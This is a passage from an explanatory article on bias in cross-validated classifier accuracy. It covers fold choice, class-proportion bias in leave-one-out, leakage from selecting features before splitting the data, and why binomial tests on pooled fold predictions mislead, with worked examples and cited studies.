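# Bias in cross-validated accuracy, and why binomial tests on dependent folds mislead

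## What cross-validation measures and how the binomial test is applied to it

Cross-validation estimates how well a classifier will do on new data when the only data available are those used to build it. A classifier is a rule that assigns a label to an example, such as "tumour" or "no tumour" to a patient based on several thousand gene measurements. A learning algorithm builds the rule from a training set of examples with known labels. A test set is a separate set of labelled examples used to check the finished rule. Accuracy is the share of test examples that the classifier labels correctly, and error is one minus accuracy. The chance level is the accuracy expected when the data carry no information about the labels, which is 50% for two equally common classes.

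The test set has to be separate because a classifier usually does well on the examples it was trained on. Berrar (2024), in *Cross-validation*, gives the example of a polynomial of degree n − 1, which passes exactly through n points, noise included, and is then likely to predict the next point badly. The risk of such overfitting grows with the number of measurements per example. Boulesteix, Strobl and colleagues (2008), in *Evaluating Microarray-based Classifiers*, point out that with thousands of genes per patient, an analyst can find a rule that classifies nearly every training patient correctly and still fails on new ones.

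### Dividing twenty examples

Take a study of 20 people, ten with a disease and ten without. In K-fold cross-validation the analyst divides them at random into K parts of equal size, the folds. With K = 5, each fold holds four people. The analyst trains a classifier on the 16 people in folds 2 to 5 and uses it to label the four in fold 1. Then comes a new classifier, trained from scratch on folds 1, 3, 4 and 5, which labels fold 2, and so on until every fold has served once as the test set. This produces five classifiers and 20 predictions, one per person, and each prediction comes from a classifier whose training set left that person out. If 14 of the 20 are right, the cross-validated accuracy is 70%. In symbols,

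$$\hat{A} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} I\left(\hat{f}_{-k(i)}(x_i) = y_i\right)$$

where $x_i$ holds the measurements of person $i$, $y_i$ is that person's true label, $\hat{f}_{-k(i)}$ is the classifier trained without the fold that contains person $i$, and $I$ equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one.

A random division can produce a fold of four patients and no healthy people. Stratified cross-validation prevents this by giving every fold the same class proportions as the whole dataset, which here means two patients and two healthy people per fold.

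Leave-one-out is the case K = n. With 20 people, it trains 20 classifiers, each on 19 people, and tests each one on the person left out. Only one such division exists, so leave-one-out always gives the same result for a given dataset if the learning algorithm has no random steps. In five-fold cross-validation, another random division of the same 20 people might yield 12 correct predictions, or 15. Repeated cross-validation averages over several divisions. Ten repetitions of the five-fold scheme produce 50 classifiers and 200 predictions, but those predictions still concern only 20 people, so a significance test should not count them as 200 independent observations.

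Many classifiers also have settings to tune, such as how many similar past cases to consult before choosing a label. Nested cross-validation tunes these settings with a second cross-validation inside each training set and uses the outer fold only to measure accuracy.

### Which accuracy the estimate refers to

A clinic would use a final classifier that the analyst trains on all 20 people, rather than any of the five classifiers in the example. It is therefore not obvious which classifier the 70% accuracy describes.

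Let $A(D)$ be the accuracy that the classifier trained on dataset $D$ would reach on an unlimited number of new people. It depends on who was in $D$, since a different 20 people would have produced a somewhat better or worse classifier. The average of $A(D)$ over all datasets of $n$ people from the same population, $A_n = \mathbb{E}[A(D)]$, describes the training procedure rather than any one classifier. According to Boulesteix and colleagues, a team designing a classifier for medical practice needs to know $A(D)$, while a general comparison of classification methods needs $A_n$. They add that few articles distinguish the two.

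Cross-validation is not always most informative about the classifier at hand, even though it uses that classifier's own data. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2022), in *Cross-validation*, prove this for a standard case, ordinary least-squares regression with normally distributed noise of constant size and squared error as the score. Once the features are given, the cross-validation estimate is statistically independent of the true error of the fitted model. This is because the estimate depends on the data only through the residuals (the differences between observed and fitted values), the true error depends on the data only through the fitted coefficients, and residuals and coefficients are independent in this model.

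The result implies that if a second team had a dataset with exactly the same features but freshly drawn outcomes, its cross-validation estimate would be as good a guide to the first team's model as the first team's own estimate. Bates and colleagues also show that, when the numbers of examples and features grow in proportion, the estimate is closer on average to the error of the procedure than to the error of the particular model. Their theorem covers linear regression, not classifiers in general, but they cite work from as early as 1995 which observed that cross-validation only weakly tracks the error of the particular model. The distinction matters less when examples are plentiful relative to features, which is far from the case in small studies with many measurements.

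The five classifiers in the example each learned from 16 people, not 20, so strictly speaking, cross-validation estimates the average accuracy at the reduced training size. This is $A_{16}$ for five folds of four people and $A_{19}$ for leave-one-out. *Bootstrapping the Cross-Validation Estimate* (2023) targets this quantity.

### Bias and variance

Imagine a thousand teams, each of which recruits 20 new people and runs its own five-fold cross-validation. Bias is the gap between the average of their thousand estimates and the accuracy that they want to know. Variance measures how widely the estimates scatter around their own average. The two add up to the mean squared error:

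$$\mathbb{E}\left[(\hat{A} - A_n)^2\right] = \left(\mathbb{E}[\hat{A}] - A_n\right)^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\hat{A})$$

If a team wants to estimate the accuracy of its own classifier, $A(D)$, the error has a further term. Bates and colleagues show that in their linear setting this term is approximately the variance of $A(D)$, because the estimate and $A(D)$ are almost uncorrelated.

Bias and variance call for different remedies. Suppose the true accuracy is 70%. If a team lets information about the test examples leak into training, its estimates may cluster closely around 80%. Repeating the cross-validation with new divisions would only cluster them more closely around the wrong number, so the team has to change its procedure. A team that avoids this leak but has data from only 20 people may still get an estimate far from 70%. If its predictions were independent, the standard deviation of its estimate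 would be $\sqrt{0.7 \times 0.3 / 20}$, or about 10 percentage points, and results anywhere from 50% to 90% would be unremarkable. With 100 people, the standard deviation would fall to 4.6 points. More data is the main remedy for this scatter. Repeated cross-validation removes only the part that comes from the random division, and Berrar cites evidence that the gain is slight.

Accuracy estimates from real data vary at least this much. According to *Cross-validation failure* (2017), a cross-validated accuracy in a small brain-imaging study has a 5% chance of being 10 points above the true value and a 5% chance of being 10 points below it, however the analyst splits the data.

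Scatter also makes 50% a poor threshold for judging a two-class classifier. Combrisson and Jerbi (2015), in *Exceeding chance level by chance*, generated random noise, assigned it arbitrarily to two classes and ran standard classifiers with cross-validation, varying the sample size from 24 to 500. With small samples, accuracy sometimes reached 70% or higher, even though there was no real difference between the classes.

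### The binomial test

How far above 50% must an accuracy be, then, before chance becomes a poor explanation? The binomial test treats each prediction as the flip of a coin that comes up "correct" with probability p, the chance level. The probability of k or more correct predictions out of n is

$$P(X \ge k) = \sum_{i=k}^{n} \binom{n}{i} p^i (1-p)^{n-i}$$

With c equally common classes, p = 1/c. If the probability is 5% or less, the result counts as significant at the 5% level.

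Suppose that a classifier makes 100 independent predictions and the chance level is 50%. If it performs at chance, the probability of 59 or more correct predictions is about 0.044, and of 58 or more about 0.067, so 59 is the smallest count that is significant at the 5% level. With this threshold, about 4.4% of classifiers that perform at chance would appear to be better than chance. The rate is slightly below 5% because counts are whole numbers.

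Combrisson and Jerbi supply a look-up table of thresholds. Their entry for 100 predictions and two classes is 58.0%, or 58 correct predictions, which is one fewer than the count just derived because the software function behind the table returns the highest count that is still not significant. An accuracy is therefore significant only if it exceeds the table's entry.

| Independent predictions, two classes | Value to exceed at the 5% level (Combrisson and Jerbi) | Smallest significant count |
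|---|---|---|
| 20 | 70.0% | 15 (75.0%) |
| 40 | 62.5% | 26 (65.0%) |
| 100 | 58.0% | 59 (59.0%) |
| 200 | 56.0% | 113 (56.5%) |
| 500 | 53.6% | 269 (53.8%) |

In small samples, a difference of one prediction matters. The 14 correct out of 20 in the earlier example exactly match the 70% entry, but guessing by coin flip would get at least 14 correct 5.8% of the time.

Müller-Putz, Scherer and colleagues (2008) give a different answer for 59 out of 100 in *Better than random?*, an early guide to such testing for brain-computer interfaces, devices that turn brain signals into commands. They use this count as an example and judge it not significantly different from chance, because their 95% limits run from 40.39% to 59.61%. Those limits are two-sided, so half of the 5% is reserved for surprisingly low accuracies. The threshold of 59 is one-sided, with all of the 5% assigned to high accuracies,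 which suits the question of whether a classifier beats chance. Either choice is defensible if the analyst makes it before seeing the result.

For a fixed classifier and a separate test set, the binomial test is exact under the conditions Langford (2005) gives in *Tutorial on Practical Prediction Theory for Classification*. Whoever builds the classifier must commit to it without knowledge of the test examples, and the examples must be drawn independently from one population. Langford calls the second condition the only assumption in the framework that nobody can verify. In his example of forecasting rain, successive days resemble each other, so a hundred consecutive days are not a hundred independent trials, but well-separated days come reasonably close. Ten scans of one patient are not independent trials for the same reason.

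### Why small studies test cross-validated accuracy

The exact version of the binomial test needs a separate test set, which a small study can rarely spare. If the team with 20 participants sets five aside, it trains on 15 and can measure accuracy only in steps of 20 percentage points. Under coin flipping, the probability of getting all five correct is 0.031 and the probability of getting at least four correct is 0.19, so only a perfect score would be significant. With ten set aside, the team would need nine correct from a classifier trained on only ten participants. Cross-validation gets a prediction for all 20 and still trains on most of them each time.

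Datasets of this sort are common in medicine, neuroscience and genetics, where each example may be a patient, a scan or a tissue sample. The gene-expression studies that Boulesteix and colleagues reviewed typically had 20 to 300 patients, with 5,000 to 50,000 variables for each. The 2026 review *Computational predictive processing models of consciousness* covers 30 studies of patients with disorders of consciousness, 16 of which had fewer than 50 patients. Another 2026 review, *Artificial intelligence in deep brain stimulation for movement disorders*, reports that 26.4% of studies had more features than training examples. About 31% of the studies in that review used K-fold cross-validation, another 10% used leave-one-out, and 21% used a single training/test split.

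Collecting data from new patients at another hospital would be better still, but Berrar notes that this is often not feasible. *From Single-Modal to Multi-Modal Artificial Intelligence in Alzheimer's Disease* (Menezes, Barbosa and Rodrigues, 2026) found that only about 4% of 278 studies had tested their models on an independent group of people.

Many researchers use the binomial formula to get a p-value for cross-validated accuracy. As Noirhomme, Lesenfants and colleagues (2014) describe in *Biased binomial assessment of cross-validated estimation of classification accuracies*, the analyst adds up the correct predictions from all the folds and enters the total as if one classifier had made them all independently. For the 20 people above, that means k = 14 and n = 20, although five different classifiers did the labelling. A recent example is *Where do I go?*, a 2025 study that decodes brain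 activity during the viewing of scenes. The researchers computed a five-fold cross-validated accuracy for each participant and compared it with a binomial threshold at the 5% level. They preferred this to a permutation test, which shuffles the labels and repeats the analysis many times, because it takes far less computing and, they argued, is about as reliable above 100 trials. But results from different folds are correlated, and when Noirhomme and colleagues cross-validated classifiers on random data, the accuracies did not follow the binomial distribution.

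## Choosing the folds, and why the estimate can come out too low

The number of folds and the way people are divided among them can both make a cross-validated estimate pessimistic, meaning lower on average than the final classifier's accuracy. With few folds, each classifier trains on much less data than the final one. With one person per fold, leaving that person out makes their class rarer in the training set, which can push the estimate far below chance.

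### Training on fewer examples

Suppose that accuracy rises with the number of training examples n along the invented learning curve

$$a(n) = 0.85 - \frac{2}{n}$$

A team trains its final classifier on all 40 people in its dataset, and that classifier has a true accuracy of 80%. The classifiers in the cross-validation are trained on fewer people, so they are less accurate.

| Scheme | People in each training set | Expected estimate | Shortfall |
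|---|---|---|---|
| 2-fold | 20 | 75.0% | 5.0 points |
| 5-fold | 32 | 78.8% | 1.2 points |
| 10-fold | 36 | 79.4% | 0.6 points |
| Leave-one-out | 39 | 79.9% | 0.1 points |

In general, K-fold cross-validation trains on n(K − 1)/K examples, so on this curve the bias is

$$a\left(\frac{K-1}{K}\,n\right) - a(n) = -\frac{2}{(K-1)\,n}$$

Most of the gain therefore comes from the first few extra folds. Going from ten folds to leave-one-out recovers less than half a percentage point, whereas an accuracy of 80% on 40 independent predictions has a standard deviation of 6.3 points.

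How much this training-size bias matters depends on how the number of features compares with the number of examples. According to Bates and colleagues, if the number of features stays fixed as the dataset grows, the bias typically shrinks in proportion to 1/n, as on the invented curve. The standard deviation of the estimate shrinks only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias soon becomes negligible. With 400 people, the five-fold shortfall would be about 0.1 points, against a standard deviation of 2 points.

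The bias persists as the sample grows if the number of features grows in proportion and the model uses all of them. In least-squares regression with normally distributed features and a large sample, the expected squared error is σ²r/(r − 1), where r is the number of training examples per feature and σ² is the variance of the noise. With two examples per feature, the error is 2σ². Five-fold cross-validation trains on only 1.6 examples per feature, which raises the expected error to 2.67σ², and ten-fold cross-validation trains on 1.8, which raises it to 2.25σ². In simulations of such a setting by Bates and colleagues, using ten folds, the bias was still much smaller than the variance.

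The hardest case to predict is a sparse model, which picks a few useful features from a very large number. Such a method might find the informative genes with 40 patients and miss them with 32, so the bias may be appreciable. Many gene-expression studies are of this kind. Bates and colleagues note that using more folds as n grows reduces the bias in all three settings. (Their text has the expected error estimate as typically smaller than the true error, which would make cross-validation optimistic. This looks like a slip, since a classifier trained on fewer examples usually makes more errors.)

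The bias is small in simulations with few features. In *Estimating misclassification error*, Ounpraseuth, Lensing and colleagues (2012) drew 1,000 samples of 50 examples, with 25 per class, five features and poorly separated classes. Their classifiers had an average true error of 38.3%. The average leave-one-out estimate was 38.8% and the average ten-fold estimate was 39.2%, so cross-validation understated accuracy by 0.5 and 0.9 points. Across samples, the gap between the estimated and true error had a standard deviation of about 8 points. With 100 examples, both methods' average estimates were within about 0.2 points of the average true error.

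*Prediction error estimation* compared methods for small genomic studies in which analysts select features from thousands of candidates. It found that estimates from a single split into training and test data were seriously biased. Leave-one-out and ten-fold cross-validation were among the methods with the smallest bias when the classifier was diagonal discriminant analysis, a simple method that ignores correlations between genes.

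### Class proportions that shift against the test example

The argument so far favours using as many folds as possible, but leave-one-out has its own problem. It is easiest to see with a majority-vote classifier, which ignores the features and gives everyone the label that is more common in its training set. If the two classes are equally common in the population, this classifier will label about half of new people correctly.

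Suppose an analyst tests this classifier by leave-one-out on ten people from class A and ten from class B. When the analyst holds out an A, the training set has nine As and ten Bs, so the classifier predicts B. When the analyst holds out a B, the classifier predicts A. It gets all 20 people wrong, so its cross-validated accuracy is 0%. Parker, Günter and Bedo (2007), in *Stratification bias in low signal microarray studies*, credit this observation to Kohavi's *A Study of Cross-Validation and Bootstrap for Accuracy Estimation and Model Selection* (1995).

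Larger folds weaken the effect but do not remove it if the analyst fills them at random. In five-fold cross-validation of the same 20 people, a fold might hold three As and one B. The training set then has seven As and nine Bs, so the majority-vote classifier predicts B for all four people and gets only one right. Averaged over all possible random divisions, it scores 33%. With stratified folds of two As and two Bs, it scores 50%, as it should.

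This happens because the dataset's composition is fixed. If each person's label were decided by a coin flip, the held-out person's label would be independent of the others, and majority vote would score 50% on average under leave-one-out. Datasets that happened to split 10–10 would still score 0%, but all other splits would score above 50%, with an 11–9 split scoring 55%. A team that recruits ten patients and ten healthy people gets the 10–10 split every time.

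For accuracy, the effect is severe only when the classes are about equal. With 12 As and 8 Bs, the classifier always answers A and scores 60% under leave-one-out, as it would on new people from a population with those proportions. However, the problem returns when analysts balance unequal classes, which Parker and colleagues point out they often do, by discarding examples from the larger class or giving the smaller class more weight.

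Real classifiers do use the features, but most also take account of how common each class is in the training data. Parker and colleagues explain the consequence with Bayes' theorem. For a person with measurements x,

$$\log\frac{P(A \mid x)}{P(B \mid x)} = \log\frac{f_A(x)}{f_B(x)} + \log\frac{\pi_A}{\pi_B}$$

where $f_A(x)$ and $f_B(x)$ describe how likely such measurements are in each class, and $\pi_A$ and $\pi_B$ are the class proportions. With one A held out of the 10–10 dataset, the last term is log(9/10), or about −0.1. The classifier will label this person correctly only if the measurements favour A by a ratio of more than 10 to 9. That is a trivial hurdle for a strong signal. If the measurements carry almost no information, though, the last term decides the label, and it always points the wrong way.

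### The effect on the AUC

The problem is more widespread for the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUC), which many medical studies report alongside accuracy. Before assigning a label, a classifier usually gives each person a score, such as an estimated probability of disease. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient has a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 means chance performance, 1 means a perfect ranking and 0 means a perfectly reversed one.

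Austin, Pe’er and Korem (2025), in *Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation*, derive the size of the shift. Code patients as 1 and healthy people as 0, and let μ be the share of patients among N people. If the analyst holds out a person with label y, the share of patients in the training set becomes

$$\mu_{-} = \frac{\mu N - y}{N-1}$$

This equals (μN − 1)/(N − 1) when the person held out is a patient and μN/(N − 1) when the person is healthy. The two values differ by 1/(N − 1), which is 5.3 percentage points for 20 people and 0.4 points for 250.

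Even a difference of 0.4 points can change the AUC, because the AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a classifier learns nothing from the features and scores each person by the share of patients in its training set. Every patient then scores slightly lower than every healthy person, and the AUC is 0 whatever the sample size. Austin and colleagues also tried a dummy rule that outputs the negative of that share. It reached an AUC of 1 on random data, because the training average reveals the label of the person held out. Ordinary classifiers tend to predict values close to the training average rather than its negative, so this form of leakage usually lowers their results.

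To measure the effect on ordinary classifiers, Austin and colleagues generated null data with 20 random features per example and between 10% and 90% of examples in one class. Most of the datasets had at least 250 examples. A fair method should give an average AUC of 0.5. Under leave-one-out, logistic regression averaged 0.23, while random forests and a nearest-neighbour classifier both averaged 0.48. The logistic regression used a regularisation penalty, which held its coefficients close to zero and so kept its predictions close to the training average. The AUC was 0 with a strong penalty and 0.48 with the weakest.

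The bias can therefore affect the choice of model as well as the reported result. An analyst who tunes the penalty by leave-one-out will tend to choose one that is too weak. Nested cross-validation does not solve this, because on random data the results stayed below chance whenever the outer loop was leave-one-out.

Austin and colleagues then took 49 datasets from the UC Irvine Machine Learning Repository and reduced each to two classes and 50 examples. With regularised logistic regression, the median AUC was 0.74 under leave-one-out and 0.81 under a rebalanced version that holds the class proportions constant. Some datasets had an AUC of 0 under leave-one-out, but none fell below 0.4 after rebalancing. Because the true AUC is unknown for real data, a higher estimate is not necessarily more accurate, but the null simulations support the view that the rebalanced estimates are closer to the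 truth. The difference was small where the signal was strong. When Austin and colleagues repeated four published medical analyses, rebalancing raised the AUC by between 0.005 and 0.021.

In *Recent paper*, a discussion of these results on the forum of the statistical software Stan, one commenter objects that the problem has long been known and is much milder with smooth scores, such as the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct label. In the 10–10 example, a classifier that predicts the training share gives the correct label a probability of 47.4% instead of 50%. Its log score falls only from −0.69 to −0.75, while its accuracy drops from 50% to 0%. The commenter accepts that balancing may help for accuracy and AUC.

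### Class means that move in opposite directions

Accuracy can fall below chance even when every fold has the right class proportions. Jamalabadi, Alizadeh and colleagues (2016), in *Classification based hypothesis testing in neuroscience*, attribute this to the class means. The mean of a class over the whole dataset is fixed, so if the test examples from that class average above it, the training examples must average below it.

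Let d be the difference between the mean of class A and the mean of class B in the whole dataset. With exactly stratified folds, the differences in the training and test sets satisfy

$$d_{\text{train}} = \frac{K\,d - d_{\text{test}}}{K-1}$$

If the two classes have the same overall mean, d = 0 and the two differences always have opposite signs. If the classifier learns that A lies above B, then A lies below B in the test set.

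The same can happen when d is small but not zero. Suppose 12 examples of A average 0.1 on some measurement and 12 examples of B average −0.1. In three-fold cross-validation, one fold might contain four As that average −0.4 and four Bs that average 0.4. The remaining As then average 0.35 and the remaining Bs −0.35. A classifier that draws its boundary at zero and labels everything above it A will get most of that fold wrong. Etzel (2016), in a blog post on the paper, simulated a dataset of this size with a true difference of 0.2 between the class means. In one fold, the classifier labelled only one of eight test examples correctly.

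Jamalabadi and colleagues argue that this does not average out over the folds of one dataset. It does average out over many datasets. If the examples are independent and the features carry no information, each fold's test examples are independent of its training set, and exactly stratified cross-validation has an expected accuracy of 50%. But the mechanism does change the shape of the distribution of accuracies. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that with small samples and weak effects, some accuracies fell far below chance, while the most common were somewhat above it. So this mechanism can explain a very low accuracy in one study, but it does not make cross-validation pessimistic on average. It also makes slightly above-chance results more common than a symmetric distribution would suggest.

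Etzel finds the explanation plausible and consistent with the experience that below-chance results tend to appear when statistical power is low. But Etzel questions some of the evidence. The paper's null distributions had odd shapes, not the roughly normal ones Etzel expects, and the team shuffled the labels differently from how Etzel usually recommends. The mechanism also doesn't account for every low result. One reader of the post reported about 30% accuracy in decoding which of two sounds had been played, although shuffled labels gave 50%. Etzel thought a labelling or processing error was a more likely cause.

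### Choosing the number of folds and balancing them

Training-size bias is smaller with more folds, but class-proportion bias makes ordinary leave-one-out a poor choice when the signal is weak. Exact stratification can deal with both if the class sizes allow it. With folds of equal size, K has to divide the number of examples in each class, so a study of 20 patients and 20 healthy people can use 2, 4, 5, 10 or 20 folds. With 20 folds, each holds one patient and one healthy person, and every classifier trains on 38 people. On the invented learning curve, the expected estimate is then 79.7%, almost the same as for leave-one-out. The reply on the Stan forum describes leaving out two examples at a time as the traditional remedy.

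With 15 people in each class, the common choice of ten folds would put three people in each fold, and Parker and colleagues point out that three people cannot be split evenly between two classes. Three, five or 15 folds would work. Software that offers stratified folds usually matches the class proportions as closely as it can, so a method labelled "stratified" may still leave small imbalances, which can lower the AUC. Austin and colleagues tested stratified folds of five examples on random data. When one class made up 20%, 40%, 60% or 80% of the data, the folds could match the proportions exactly, and the AUC averaged 0.50. At 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% they could not, and the AUCs were below 0.45.

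Some class sizes make exact stratification impossible. For example, a team with 17 patients and 23 healthy people has no suitable K, because 17 and 23 have no common divisor except 1. The team could drop two patients and three healthy people and use five folds, but it would lose an eighth of its data.

Austin and colleagues propose rebalanced leave-one-out, which wastes less data. For each person held out, the analyst also removes one randomly chosen person of the opposite class from the training set. In the 10–10 example, every classifier trains on nine As and nine Bs, so the class balance of the training set no longer depends on the held-out person's class. Parker and colleagues had already recommended a balanced form of leave-one-out in 2007.

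This procedure leaves each classifier with one fewer training example. On the invented curve with 40 people, this lowers the expected estimate by about 0.1 points. The loss can matter more when one class is very small. With five patients and 45 healthy people, every training set contains only four patients, whereas ordinary leave-one-out would keep all five in 45 of the 50 training sets. The result also depends on which people the procedure removes, so the analyst may want to average over several random choices.

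Folds of more than one person need less rebalancing if the analyst first stratifies them as far as possible. In an earlier version of their paper, Austin, Pe'er and Korem (2024) consider 50 positive and 50 negative examples in folds of five. Each fold contains at least two of each class, so only the fifth example unbalances the training set. Removing one training example of the opposite class to the fifth leaves 47 of each class, whereas removing one for each of the five held-out examples would leave 45.

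Austin and colleagues advise against correcting the scores afterwards, for instance by subtracting each classifier's average prediction on its own training set, because this can overcorrect. A nearest-neighbour classifier that copies the label of the single most similar example outputs only 0 or 1, so many of its outputs are tied. Subtracting the training average breaks these ties in favour of the correct order, because the average is lower whenever the person held out is a patient. On random data, the AUC then came out above 0.5.

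The AUC also depends on how the analyst combines the folds. Pooling computes one AUC from the scores of all folds, so it compares scores from different classifiers whose training sets had different class proportions. Parker and colleagues recommend computing an AUC within each fold and averaging the AUCs, because this compares only scores from the same classifier. Averaging needs both classes in every fold, so it is impossible with leave-one-out, and it can be noisier. With five folds of two patients and two healthy people each, the averaged AUC uses 20 comparisons between a patient and a healthy person, while the pooled AUC uses all 100. If the folds are equal in size, the choice doesn't affect accuracy, because the average over folds equals the overall share of correct predictions.

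To limit bias in a small study, five or ten exactly stratified folds are a sensible default, and folds of one pair or rebalanced leave-one-out are worth considering if the learning curve is still steep. The number of folds also affects significance tests, because it changes how widely results scatter on null data. Jamalabadi and colleagues found that using few folds, such as two, was generally more sensitive to real effects, even though the average accuracy was often considerably lower. A team that only wants to know whether there is any signal may therefore choose fewer folds than one that wants to report how accurate its classifier is.

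### Recognising the problem

The most visible symptom is an accuracy well below chance. Where chance is 50%, Etzel treats anything below about 45% as a sign that something is wrong. This makes sense for an average over many participants or brain regions, but it is too strict for a single small dataset, since 45% of 20 people is nine correct predictions, only one fewer than expected. But if the predictions were independent coin flips, an accuracy of 30% or lower on 40 people would occur less than 1% of the time.

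Reversing the predictions and reporting 70% would be a mistake. The majority-vote classifier that scored 0% under leave-one-out would score 100% if reversed, but would still be right about only half of new people. Etzel advises looking for errors and trying to increase power. The checks include whether the labels are correct, whether each fold has the same number of examples from each class, and whether the folds follow sensible groupings in the data, such as scanner runs or people. Preprocessing can also push accuracy below chance if it removes the influence of a confounding variable from the whole dataset before dividing it. Removing that influence separately within each fold avoids this.

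Another useful check is to run a majority-vote classifier, or the real classifier with shuffled labels, through the same folds. If the average accuracy over many shuffles is clearly below 50%, the cross-validation scheme is biasing the estimate downward. This check matters most when the real result looks respectable, because a bias that lowers an AUC from 0.81 to 0.74 still leaves it well above chance and can't be detected from the result alone.

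## Keeping test information out of training, and why the estimate can come out too high

Shuffling the labels can also reveal that an estimate is too high. If a classifier averages 60% on labels unrelated to the measurements, information about the test examples has probably leaked into its training. Small studies are especially prone to such leakage when an analyst picks promising features before dividing the data, tries many settings and reports the best score, or splits related examples, such as two scans of one patient, between the training and test sets.

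### Choosing features before dividing the data

Suppose a team measures 6,000 genes in 20 patients and 20 healthy people, and none of the genes is related to the disease. If the team tests each gene for a difference between the groups at the 5% level, about 300 genes will pass by chance. The team keeps the ten with the largest differences and cross-validates a classifier on those. The team has then used data from the people in each test fold to choose the genes, even though it didn't use those data to train that fold's classifier.

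Let d again be the difference between a gene's two class means in the whole dataset. With exactly stratified folds of equal size, the differences in the test folds average exactly d. Selecting genes for a large d therefore guarantees a large average difference in the test folds, usually in the direction the classifier has learned, and this inflates the estimate. If the team selects genes using the training folds alone, only the training difference has to be large, and a useless gene's difference in the test fold is zero on average.

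Vabalas, Gowen and colleagues (2019), in *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size*, demonstrated this with 50 examples of random noise. When they chose ten features using all the examples, those features also separated the classes in the 20% of examples they then held out, and the separation grew as they enlarged the pool of features to choose from. When they chose the features without the held-out examples, the features separated the classes in those examples no better than chance.

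The effect on real data can be large. Ambroise and McLachlan (2002), in *Selection bias in gene extraction on the basis of microarray gene-expression data*, re-examined two cancer datasets, 62 colon tissue samples with 2,000 genes and 72 leukaemia samples with 7,129 genes. Other teams had reported that two or three genes were enough to classify these samples with little or no error. Ambroise and McLachlan added genes one at a time to a linear classifier. With three genes, the leave-one-out error was 6.5% for the colon data and zero for the leukaemia data, but the held-out samples had influenced the choice of genes. When they repeated the selection inside every fold of a ten-fold cross-validation, the errors were about 15% and 5%.

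They also shuffled the labels of the colon samples 20 times, which removed any real signal. This time they used a support vector machine, a classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest gap between the classes, and discarded the least useful genes step by step. When they selected genes outside the cross-validation, the average error was close to zero for 128 genes and about 10% for eight, but when they selected them inside it, the error was between 40% and 45%. That is close to the 46% error expected from assigning labels at random in the same proportions as the data, in which 40 of the 62 samples are tumours.

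A separate test set does not prevent bias if its samples were also used to choose the genes. One of the earlier teams selected genes using all the samples, then averaged the test error over 200 random splits into training and test data. It reported an error of zero for leukaemia.

The remedy is to repeat the entire gene selection inside each training set. The selected genes will then usually differ between folds, perhaps with only a few in common. They don't need to match, because the estimate applies to the whole procedure of selecting genes and training a classifier. The final classifier uses the genes that the same procedure selects from all 40 people's data.

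A common warning sign is near-perfect accuracy from a few features out of thousands, in a paper that describes feature selection before it mentions cross-validation. According to a survey that Vabalas and colleagues cite, most brain-imaging studies selected features before cross-validation. Analysts can check their own work by shuffling the labels before the selection step and running everything again. Shuffling after selection would not reveal the leak, because features chosen to fit the true labels have no special relation to the shuffled ones.

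### Tuning a classifier and reporting its best score

Even if every fold selects its own features, an analyst can leak information by trying many versions of the analysis. Suppose the data contain no signal and the analyst tries 20 versions. Each version's accuracy has a mean of 50% and a standard deviation of 5 points, as it would with 100 independent predictions. If the 20 results are independent of each other and roughly normal, the highest is on average 1.87 standard deviations above the mean:

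$$50\% + 1.87 \times 5 \approx 59.3\%$$

This is just above 59 correct out of 100, the threshold for significance in the binomial test. A single null analysis reaches that threshold 4.4% of the time, but at least one of 20 reaches it about 60% of the time.

In practice, different versions of an analysis use the same people and similar methods, so their results tend to rise and fall together. If every pair of results has correlation ρ, the average gain from picking the best is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With a correlation of 0.75, the best of 20 averages 54.7%. The gain is larger in a smaller study because each result varies more. With 25 predictions instead of 100 and the same correlation, the standard deviation is 10 points and the best of 20 again averages 59.3%.

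Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, measured this bias in simulations. They generated at least 1,000 datasets, each with 20 examples per class and 6,000 features unrelated to the labels. One classifier, shrunken centroids, pulls the average profiles of both classes towards the overall mean, then assigns a person to the class with the closest profile. They tuned the strength of this pull by ten-fold cross-validation. The other was a support vector machine, whose two settings they tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation. It used three features, which they correctly selected anew in every fold. For each dataset, they trained a final classifier with the best settings and tested it on 20,000 new examples.

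The final classifiers had a true accuracy of 50%, as they had to. The best cross-validated accuracy averaged 62.2% for shrunken centroids and 58.3% for the support vector machine. It exceeded 70% in 18.5% of the datasets for shrunken centroids and in 22.2% for the support vector machine. (The last figure comes from the results table. The abstract has 38%.)

### Nested cross-validation, step by step

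Varma and Simon's remedy is to treat tuning as part of training. Suppose a team has 20 patients and 20 healthy people, and wants to choose among 20 settings. With five outer folds and four inner folds, nested cross-validation works as follows:

1. Set aside one outer fold of four patients and four healthy people.
2. Divide the other 32 people into four inner folds and cross-validate all 20 settings on them. If the analysis selects features, select them anew in each inner training set.
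3. Take the setting with the best inner score and train a classifier with it on all 32 people.
4. Use this classifier to label the eight people in the outer fold, and discard the inner score.
5. Repeat these steps for the other four outer folds. The share of the 40 predictions that are correct is the nested estimate.

To build the final classifier, the team runs steps 2 and 3 again on all 40 people. The outer folds may have chosen five different settings, but this isn't a problem because the estimate is for the whole procedure, including how it chooses settings.

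The main drawback is the amount of computation. *RobustModelMaker* (2026) puts it at the number of outer folds times the number of inner folds times the number of settings, which here comes to 400 rounds of training, plus one for each outer fold. Ordinary five-fold cross-validation of the same 20 settings needs 100 rounds.

In Varma and Simon's simulations, nesting removed the upward bias but left the estimates somewhat too low. On null data, the nested estimate for shrunken centroids was 45.8% instead of 50%. When ten of the 6,000 features carried a real signal, the nested estimate for the support vector machine was 64.7%, against a true accuracy of 68.0%. Varma and Simon attribute these shortfalls to training on 39 examples instead of 40. That cannot explain the null result, because without a signal a classifier's true accuracy is 50% at any training size. A more likely cause is the class-proportion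 bias of their outer loop, which used leave-one-out on balanced classes.

Some uses of tuning don't need a second loop. *Nested cross-validation when selecting classifiers is overzealous for most practical applications* (2018) compares nested with ordinary cross-validation for choosing a classifier, and concludes that the nested version is excessive in most practical cases. If all the candidates' scores are too high by a similar amount, the ranking can still be right. But a team that reports the winner's score as its accuracy will then overstate that accuracy.

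### Cheaper corrections for tuning

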